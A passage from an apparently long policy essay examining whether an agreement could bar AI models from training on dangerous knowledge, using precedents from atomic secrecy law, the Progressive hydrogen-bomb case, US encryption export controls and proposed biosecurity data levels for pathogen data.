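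### Everything about atomic weapons

The Act calls the information it protects *Restricted Data*. DOE's *Restricted Data*, a page from the US Department of Energy, gives the definition, which takes in all information concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of "special nuclear material", which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

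The only exception is information that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

Under most secrecy rules, an official reads a document and decides whether to classify it. Under this definition, the subject alone makes information secret, from the moment it exists until an official releases it. This reading is known as "born secret" or "born classified". According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Atomic Energy Commission, which first administered the Act, adopted this reading as a working assumption but never used the term.

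Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Act, from December 1945, was narrower because it tried to separate basic science from technical information. People could freely share which results were possible, and only the techniques for achieving them could be restricted. His committee dropped this distinction in 1946, after news of Soviet spying on atomic projects, and put both kinds of information in one category.

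That left the Commission with hundreds of thousands of wartime documents to review, and it took more than a year to release any substantial amount. In 1948 it declassified work on mathematics and instruments and much of physics and biology, but not work on fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was still secret, so outsiders did not dare publish an original thought. The definition therefore had excellent coverage but failed the tests of notice and restraint.

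Later rules gave people more guidance by listing what officials should presume is classified and what they should presume is not. In a version of *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, the first list includes detailed designs of nuclear explosives, and the second includes information solely about public and worker health and safety. Drafters of a topic clause could publish two such lists, which would give honest developers some notice without describing a weapon.

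### Ideas from outside the government

The definition does not mention where information comes from. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private work, but that adding "whatever the source or origin" would remove the doubt. Congress never added the words, but for years this hardly mattered, because the companies working on reactors had signed contracts accepting the Commission's rules.

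In 1960, several American companies became interested in gas centrifuges, a method of enriching uranium that might eventually work in small, easily hidden plants. The Commission's staff later drafted a regulation that would have required a permit for anyone to share Restricted Data they had produced privately. In 1965, Justice Department lawyers doubted that the Act applied to private data at all. The New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee pointed out that Congress had never clearly considered the question. Some of the Commission's staff objected to more precise definitions because these would leave loopholes. The commissioners considered another version in January 1969, remained unconvinced and never issued the regulation.

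The committee also found a large gap in enforcement. No law prohibited private citizens from possessing Restricted Data, and the government could not make them submit their work for clearance before publication. The Act did require anyone who discovered something useful for producing or using atomic energy to apply for a patent or report it to the Department of Energy within six months. But if a physicist worked out a weapon design at home and ignored this duty, officials would probably not find out until she told somebody. A clause on AI training would have to apply earlier, because a developer finishes training a model long before users see its output.

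### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing how far someone could get in designing a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The project was called the *Nth Country Experiment*, after the worry that an unknown number of more countries might acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published some of the declassified records.

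The laboratory chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon that would give a small country some influence over its foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they could not infer from a member's surprised expression that they were on the right track.

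The experiment was meant to last one year. It took nearly three years and about three person-years of work, and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the final design. Nobody built the weapon. According to Dobson, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the participants that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

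The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the designers' confidence, and that the report includes a critique by two of them, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. Censors have removed so much of the critique that its objections are unclear.

Even if the design would have worked, it does not follow that any three physicists could have produced it. Frank thought not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who built the first bombs. They could read two more decades of published research, and they knew that a bomb was possible. Knowing that a bomb was possible evidently helped a good deal, and McMahon's first draft would have left that knowledge unrestricted because it was a result rather than a technique.

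Frank told officials that most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints. This is a reason to doubt that a model's written answers could replace an experienced weapons team. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that an important part of the forbidden knowledge could be derived from public material. It is especially relevant to AI because the physicists worked by reading and calculating, which models do well.

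Under the born secret reading, the law would treat whatever the physicists designed as secret, so they needed security clearances for the experiment. The Department of Energy also still withholds the report's bibliography, although all the works listed in it were unclassified.

### The Progressive

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors said it contained only information that any diligent person could find in public sources. They wanted to show that official secrecy gave people a false sense of security.

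The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which stopped the magazine from publishing the disputed parts while the case continued. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists,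 but he thought it might save a medium-sized country some time by helping it avoid dead ends.

The injunction stayed in force, but the information was published anyway. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent substantially the same material in a letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on 15 September. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter, which officials had not known it had. The government abandoned its case a day later. The case ended with *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit recorded only that it dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009).

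So no higher court decided whether the Act covers what a private person works out alone, or whether the Constitution would allow that. The government had argued in its briefs that Restricted Data stayed secret even if it was Morland's own original work. Warren held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad as applied to the article, but he did not expressly discuss the born secret reading. He also found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, so he did not have to rule on an article made up entirely of public facts. The House Committee on Government Operations considered his decision's value as a precedent unclear, but Parker thinks it is still a precedent.

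The lawsuit also led the Secretary of Defense to confirm, in a public affidavit, that Morland's article correctly described, in general, how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials normally refuse to comment on such articles to avoid confirming them, and several government scientists complained that the affidavit was itself a serious breach of security.

Withholding information can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and that well-known physicists were no longer publishing in them. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A filtered model that could answer questions about every part of a field except one narrow subject might similarly reveal that the subject is sensitive.

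### Classifying a combination

In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that it could classify even public information if someone combined it and the result threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Officials already faced this aggregation problem in their own files.

The general US classification system covers such compilations under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal. This nearly makes derivability part of a legal definition. If Swanson's idea had been a state secret in 1985, officials could have used this rule to classify a government memo that put the findings on fish oil and Raynaud's disease side by side, while leaving every published article in the library.

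The general classification system mostly leaves private research alone. President Carter's 1978 order, for instance, barred officials from classifying private work that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit, so the government could use the argument against a magazine.

American courts have ruled differently on combinations of public facts. Before the United States entered the Second World War, a man named Heine compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues and conversations at the New York World's Fair. An appeals court overturned his espionage conviction in 1945 because all his sources were lawfully open to anyone who took the trouble to find them. But in a 1978 case about names deleted from investigative files, a judge held that the names did not become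 public just because an expert could piece them together. Warren likewise gave some weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise which facts were relevant and ask the right questions.

The compilation rule is much harder to apply to a training corpus than to a secret memo. The memo is dangerous because somebody has picked out the few facts that matter, whereas a corpus is a compilation of almost everything the developer could collect, so any two public findings are probably both in it. A literal reading of the rule might forbid the whole corpus. If the rule instead forbade particular combinations, reviewers would have too many to check, because a thousand permitted findings make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

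The rule makes more sense when applied to what a model writes. If a model picks four relevant findings out of millions and puts them on one page, it has produced something like the memo, and the company that runs it can review that page. The born secret reading would presumably apply here too, so a model that worked out a weapon design from permitted material would have generated Restricted Data, even if its developer had removed every document on the subject. The government would then have a reason to act against the output, but the developer could not have prevented that output by filtering more carefully.

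### Delay and materials

Defenders of atomic secrecy argue that it delays derivation, even if it cannot prevent it. The Senate committee behind the 1946 Act called nature an open book and expected the protection to grow "weaker day by day". Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. He also described how French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, a mistake nobody noticed for about a year. If capable people can miss something so basic, keeping the right answer from them may delay them considerably.

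It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from secrecy. Countries also lacked money, materials or any wish for a hydrogen bomb, and five cases are too few to separate these causes. In 1980 the Department of Energy called the born secret concept vital to national security and said that the Act had worked in the *Progressive* case because the courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the information had come out anyway. When he suggested that the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself, the department's lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true".

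The main international agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, relies instead on inspections to keep nuclear material out of weapons. The House Committee on Government Operations thought the treaty effectively conceded that the know-how was already public. The Livermore report shows why materials are a better target for control. Two or three physicists produced the design, but the plants to make the plutonium would have cost an estimated $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a plant that size, but almost no chance of finding two people doing research in a library. The National Security Archive also regards access to nuclear material as the most significant barrier, though it agrees that design information deserves special protection.

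This makes nuclear weapons an unusually favourable case for a clause on training content. Even if the clause failed completely, a user who got a design from a model would still have no plutonium. Materials and laboratory skill are also obstacles to making chemical and biological weapons, but many of the materials have ordinary uses and are harder to control. Cyberattacks face almost no such obstacles, because a user who gets a working attack program from a model can run it on an ordinary computer.

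## Cryptography: export controls on publishable mathematics

Encryption software also runs on ordinary computers and needs no special material like plutonium, so a government that wants to keep strong encryption from other countries can only try to control mathematics and code. The United States did this from the 1970s until 2000, mainly because its intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications and encryption makes those harder to read. Officials changed their definition of what was forbidden several times, usually because someone had found a way around the old one.

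### A discovery made in secret and again in public

An encryption program scrambles a message using a number called a *key*. Until the 1970s, the sender and the recipient needed the same secret key, and one of them had to get it safely to the other. *Public-key cryptography* avoids this problem. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret a different key that unscrambles it.

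James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. None of these five had access to GCHQ's papers.

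They didn't need it, because ordinary number theory was enough. Suppose the recipient multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This works because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), and it relies on a theorem Leonhard Euler published in 1763. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret 7. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast way to split their product on an ordinary computer.

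If an agreement in 1975 had forbidden public-key cryptography, listing GCHQ's papers would have achieved nothing. Blocking the derivation would have meant removing prime numbers and remainders from mathematics. People already had the mathematics but lacked the question that public-key cryptography answered. Cocks knew from Ellis's work what kind of method to look for, and he apparently found one in an evening. Keeping the question secret may therefore have helped GCHQ keep the general idea to itself for six years and the RSA method for four.

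### Asking researchers to hold back

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), of which he was a member. He warned that its publications and conferences on cryptography might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules required a licence to export items on the US Munitions List, which included encryption equipment, or related "technical data". Foreigners read scientific journals, so publishing a paper could count as exporting it.

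The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. But Stanford's lawyers were worried, so Hellman presented two papers at a symposium that autumn in place of his students, whom the university would have found harder to defend. The government prosecuted nobody over the papers. Judge Richey (1996) recounted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* that an appeals court chose a narrow reading of "technical data" in 1978 to avoid a conflict with the Constitution, and that the State Department adopted that reading in 1984.

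Officials also used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a government agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. Anyone who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after the university protested. Like the Atomic Energy Act, the law can apply to an idea that someone developed without any secret information. However, it works only if the inventor applies for a patent before publishing, and an academic who only wants to publish has no reason to apply.

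The NSA then tried persuasion. At its request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 proposed that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and publish anyway. The scheme needed no public definition of dangerous cryptography, since reviewers could judge each manuscript separately. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption methods. Xerox complied, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

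### Counting bits

By the 1990s, the Munitions List covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as quoted by Richey. This capability clause was extremely broad, because nearly all encryption is meant to protect information. A word processor that could lock a file with a password might need the same kind of licence as a weapon.

Officials therefore used the length of the key to separate harmless encryption from the kind they wanted to control. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work of someone who tries them all. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software for export quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. From 1997 companies could also export products with 56-bit keys, provided they promised to develop *key recovery*, a way for the authorities to obtain the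 key. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998.

Also in December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to lift controls on encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market products. They removed the 64-bit limit for mass-market products two years later.

The table shows how long it takes to try every key at 90 billion keys a second. That was roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000.

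| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Key length does very well on notice and checkability, because an engineer knows it before writing the program and an inspector can usually find it in the code. But the limit on key length was a proxy for whether American intelligence could read a message, and longer keys became breakable as computers improved. By 1998 a small organisation could break a 56-bit key in days, so the limit left lawful users exposed to criminals as well as to the NSA. A threshold for AI capabilities could become outdated in the same way.

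Limits on key length also had a derivability problem, because a user can make a 56-bit cipher stronger by encrypting a message with it, then encrypting the result twice more with different keys. Banks did this with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher the US government had published in 1977. The method is called "Triple DES", and trying every combination of its keys is infeasible. The 1992 conditions also restricted combining ciphers. A product that included both of the approved 40-bit ciphers could not pass the same data through one and then the other. That stopped American companies from selling the combination, but a foreign programmer could write it in a few lines of code.

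### Code printed on paper

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It quickly spread abroad, and the government opened a criminal investigation, which it closed in 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann (1995) explains in *Author's preface to the book* that he took PGP's encryption methods, including RSA, from the open academic literature.

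The book, *PGP Source Code and Internals*, consists almost entirely of the program's *source code*, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into instructions it can run. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library, and a reader abroad could scan the pages back into a computer. A mathematician at the University of Bremen was soon doing so. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995) notes that the foreword warned the book might not be exportable, but that international booksellers seemed to ignore the warning.

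Volunteers repeated this on a larger scale in 1997. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, they took 12 volumes and 6,000 pages of PGP 5.0 source code to Norway and scanned them. Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reports that the code then appeared on a University of Oslo website, although it had already been on a Dutch site whose operators did not claim to have exported it legally.

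The publishers also made scanning easier by printing visible marks for spaces and tabs in a later edition. Volunteers could correct 100 scanned pages in half an hour to four hours. At that rate, 6,000 pages would take 30 to 240 hours, so a few people could turn an uncontrolled book into a controlled program within a week or two. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but doing so would have meant requiring publishers to get a licence because of the typeface they chose.

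### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Phil Karn, an engineer, tested the distinction between paper and disk in 1994. He asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, and officials replied that they had no jurisdiction over it. A week later he asked about a diskette holding the source code printed in Part Five of the book, and the department classified the diskette as a "defense article".

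Karn sued and lost in the district court. Richey ruled that the export statute barred him from reviewing the classification itself. Assuming that the code was speech, he held that the government was restricting it because of what it could do, not because of the ideas it expressed, and that the restriction was narrow enough to be constitutional. He found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently because, as Karn admitted, using the book took more time and effort. He refused to consider Karn's argument that foreigners could already get the code on the internet, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy.

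No higher court settled the matter. In December 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. In light of that change, the D.C. Circuit sent *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) back to the lower court. Karn (2000) writes in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he let the court dismiss his case as moot after new rules gave him, in practice, everything he had wanted.

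Daniel Bernstein's case is even more useful for drafting a clause on derivable knowledge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the regulations controlled encryption but not *one-way hash functions*, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. He thought this distinction absurd, because it is easy to build encryption from a hash function.

In a simplified version of such a cipher, the sender applies a hash function to the secret key together with the number 1, then with the number 2, and so on, to get numbers that look random. If the first three are 7, 19 and 11, the sender adds them to the letters of "CAT", counted as 3, 1 and 20. The sums are 10, 20 and 31. The alphabet starts again after 26, so 31 becomes 5 and the message becomes "JTE". The recipient, who has the same key, calculates the same three numbers and subtracts them to recover "CAT".

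Bernstein's cipher, Snuffle, was more elaborate, but its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Judge Fletcher notes in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that Bernstein left out the hash function. The code could not encrypt anything until a user added an uncontrolled hash function from elsewhere, but the State Department controlled the code anyway. It first demanded licences for an academic paper on Snuffle, the source code, and instructions that translated the code almost word for word into English. After Bernstein sued, it dropped the licence requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions.

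Fletcher, writing for a two-to-one majority, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, meaning a restriction imposed before publication, because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review the result. She did not hold that all software is speech, and she left open the status of *object code*, the translated instructions that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine.

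The ruling stood for less than five months before Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, a court ended the case in July 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

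Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He sent the case back to the lower court to consider the amended rules, without striking down the controls, and added that the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural".

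Of the three appeals, therefore, only *Junger* left a standing ruling that source code is protected speech, and it does not settle when the government may restrict that speech. None of the cases concerned training an AI model, but they suggest that American judges would ask who decides what a content clause covers, how quickly they decide, and whether anyone can appeal. The government had argued that publishing the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* would directly and immediately endanger national security, but it made no such claim in *Bernstein*.

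### What survived in 2000

Commercial demand added to the pressure from the lawsuits. By the late 1990s, banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign programmers could supply it. The founder of C2Net, an American software company, later explained that he had hired a team to write its encryption software abroad. Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes his recollection that most other companies chose to sell "broken products" to foreign customers. He was not a neutral observer, but American companies clearly had a reason to want the limits removed.

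In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most restrictions on exporting publicly available encryption source code. It also let companies sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Controls on less widely available products and bans on exports to embargoed countries remained. The Wassenaar list still controls many products with keys longer than 56 bits, but it has broad exemptions for mass-market products and public-domain software.

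The government had effectively stopped trying to keep the mathematics secret, but it still had some control over products and customers. By that time the restrictions had probably achieved some of what the NSA wanted. If most exported software used weak encryption, so did most foreign users, even though anyone who cared enough could download PGP.

### Intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed on a new control that repeated some of the old mistakes. They wanted to restrict surveillance tools that companies were selling to repressive governments. They defined *intrusion software* roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data, or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

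They controlled products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the "technology" (meaning information) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A researcher in Canada who found a flaw in a German company's web browser might therefore need an export licence to send the company a working demonstration, because the details that let the company understand the attack would also help someone develop intrusion software.

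The Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015. Security companies and researchers objected strongly, and the department did not put the rules into force. The same year, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan, reportedly because the controls were difficult to comply with. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology shared to respond to a cyber incident or for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it.

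The drafters had defined intrusion software by its function, which defenders also have to understand. They fixed the definition by adding an exemption based on who receives the information and why. Such an exemption is possible because a researcher sends a report to a particular company. It would be hard to copy into a clause on training content, because a training corpus has no particular recipient. A model trained on a thousand reports written for the people fixing the flaws may explain those flaws to anyone who asks.

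### "Required" and "in the public domain"

Export controls already apply to some AI training data and models. Kolja Brockmann explained how in a 2026 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Control lists name physical products, often with a performance threshold, and also cover related software and technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product, a definition that could include training data and trained models.

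The controls cover technology only if it is *required*, meaning responsible for reaching or exceeding the controlled level of performance. They generally exempt information *in the public domain* and basic scientific research.

For example, suppose a list controls milling machines accurate to 4 micrometres or better, and a manufacturer makes one accurate to 10. A manual on keeping the bearings clean is useful for both machines, so it is not required. A table of corrections that improves the accuracy from 10 micrometres to 4 is required, unless it is already in the public domain.

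Brockmann writes that basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly be exempt under this standard because they have so many uses. Data is easier to classify if someone has selected and labelled it for a particular job, since that work shows what the model is for. Many arms manufacturers prepare their own data, which makes it easier for officials to classify. But Brockmann warns that controlling all widely applicable datasets and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

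The two tests would keep a clause on AI training narrow, but they would do almost nothing to stop prohibited knowledge from being derived. All four of Swanson's findings about fish oil and Raynaud's disease were in medical journals, so they would be exempt as public-domain information. Even if they had been unpublished, it would be hard to call any one of them "required", because either the two findings about viscosity or the two about platelets are enough to reach the conclusion. In the tiger example, "striped" is necessary for describing a tiger but also for describing a zebra, so it would fail the "required" test for the same reason as the manual on bearings. Both tests are designed to leave general premises free, and people can derive prohibited knowledge from those premises.

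Export controls also apply to transfers. A company that collects data and trains a model in its own country, employing only that country's citizens, has exported nothing. So a treaty that borrowed these definitions would still need to regulate training itself.

### Free premises and a controlled answer

A model trained only on exempt material can still produce information that falls under export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already covers such outputs. ITAR defines technical data by what the information is useful for, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

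The article describes a test in which Law Reform Institute staff and an expert on ITAR classification put plain questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category of weapons or equipment that the expert thought ITAR would probably cover. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they kept the categories secret. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that models can produce text that appears to be export-controlled, but weaker evidence that the text would help an arms manufacturer.

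The public-domain exemption might not cover such an answer, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something that nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not a publication. Just Security also argues that the company running the model would count as the exporter, even if the user had tricked the model. This is the article's reading, and the responsible agencies had not issued authoritative guidance when it appeared. If this reading is correct, American law allows a developer to train a model on all of the public facts but may penalise the developer if the model tells a user what follows from them.

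Applying that rule to a chatbot would be very difficult. According to Just Security, an expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can hide. If a company's chatbot gave a million technical answers a day and each took two hours to classify, the company would need 250,000 experts working eight-hour days. It would have to use an automated filter instead, which would make the same errors as a filter applied to a training corpus.

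### How far the comparison goes

A ban on weapons knowledge could succeed despite this history. Encryption had millions of lawful users, and online shops needed it, so businesses had a strong reason to oppose the controls. Very few people have a lawful reason to ask a general-purpose model how to produce a nerve agent, so a narrow clause would face much less commercial opposition. But a clause that covered virology in general would restrict vaccine makers and hospitals, and they would probably fight it as hard as software companies fought the limits on encryption keys.

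The harm from a chemical or biological weapon is also more obvious than the harm from exporting encryption. The government could say that encryption would make some foreign messages unreadable, but it could not easily identify anyone harmed by Karn's diskette, especially when the same code was already available abroad. With AI models, it is still hard to show how much a particular model adds to what a person could do without it.

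Encryption was also unusually easy to derive and use. Snuffle fit on fewer than four pages, and anyone with a computer could test a finished program immediately. This history is therefore a better guide to banning knowledge about cyberattacks than to banning knowledge about biology or chemistry, where materials and laboratory skill also matter.

Partial success is not worth the same in the two cases, however. The NSA gained something whenever a foreign company bought weak software, even if its neighbour used PGP. With weapons, a control that stops most people could still fail catastrophically because of one capable group. Such a control would be most useful against people who rely on what the model already knows. Someone able to find the missing papers and paste them into a prompt could get around it, much as the volunteers in Norway got around export controls by scanning 6,000 pages, except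 that the papers may fit on one page and need no proofreading.

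## Naming biological data by what it would teach a model

James Ellis and Clifford Cocks needed only mathematics to discover public-key cryptography, but biologists learn much of what they know about viruses from measurements whose results nobody could have calculated. An agreement could forbid training on the kinds of measurement that would teach a model something dangerous, whichever paper or database they appear in.

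Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) make the most developed proposal of this kind in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* and a companion article in *Science*. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
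|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with a log of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in other animals cross between species, persist or escape detection | Proof of identity and credentials |
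| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses could be worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would run their programs inside a secure facility.

The lowest restricted level covers *sequence data*, which records the order of the building blocks in a gene or protein. The higher levels mostly cover *functional data*, which links a sequence to what it does. For the washing-powder enzyme, the sequence is a string of 100 letters, and the functional data is a table of how well each altered version works in cold water. Bloomfield and colleagues put functional data higher because cells and organisms are too complicated for a virus's genes alone to be a good guide to its behaviour. *Dual-use capabilities of concern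 of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) also describes functional data as a current barrier to more capable models.

The proposal controls access only to newly created data. An agreement on training content would use the proposal's categories but could also apply them to older data, because a developer can leave a public database out of a training corpus even though nobody can recall it from the internet. The restrictions would affect about 1 percent of biological data, according to an estimate the host quotes in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's lead authors.

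### "Reasonably anticipated"

Each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" the properties in the table. This wording has good coverage because it includes kinds of data that nobody has produced yet, but it gives poor notice because a biologist must forecast what some future AI system will learn. If 200 measurements of the enzyme are too few to teach today's models anything useful but enough for next year's, the same data would move up a level without anyone having changed it.

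Bloomfield and colleagues criticise almost the same phrase in older American rules, under which scientists judge whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious. They give this as an example of a vague standard applied by people without the right expertise. They want an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective rules that state the family of viruses, the characteristics measured and the quantity of data. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it. They would also get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body, two protections that were missing from the encryption rules in *Bernstein*.

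The US government's new policy on high-risk biological research takes the opposite approach. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, it focuses on the potential consequences of research rather than on a limited list of pathogens. This can work for a funding agency that reviews proposals one at a time, but AI developers have to sort millions of files with a program, so they need something closer to the board's rules.

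For the harmless enzyme, a clause in that style might read:

> *Data-type clause:* No Party shall train a general-purpose model, or let anyone in its jurisdiction train one, on more than 1,000 measurements of how changes to a washing-powder enzyme affect its performance in cold water.

A developer would know before training that a table of all 1,900 single changes was forbidden. But a developer could split the table into two files of 950 rows, so the limit has to apply to the whole corpus. The drafters would also have to say whether values predicted by software count as measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues include both predicted and experimentally determined protein structures in BDL-1. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise replace the forbidden table with good predictions of the same values.

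### Leaving viruses out

Two groups of developers had already tried excluding data. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed viral proteins from the training data of the version they released openly. Evo 2 learns to predict the next unit of a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict text. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, it trained on about 9 trillion units. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both models did poorly on tasks about the excluded viruses, which Bloomfield and colleagues take as early evidence for their approach.

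Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that adding viral data back to Evo 2 restored some of the missing ability, though the model did only modestly better than chance on one test.

There is no otherwise identical Evo 2 trained on those viruses, so it is hard to say how much ability the model lost from the exclusion or how much of it later returned. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, made this comparison with another family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

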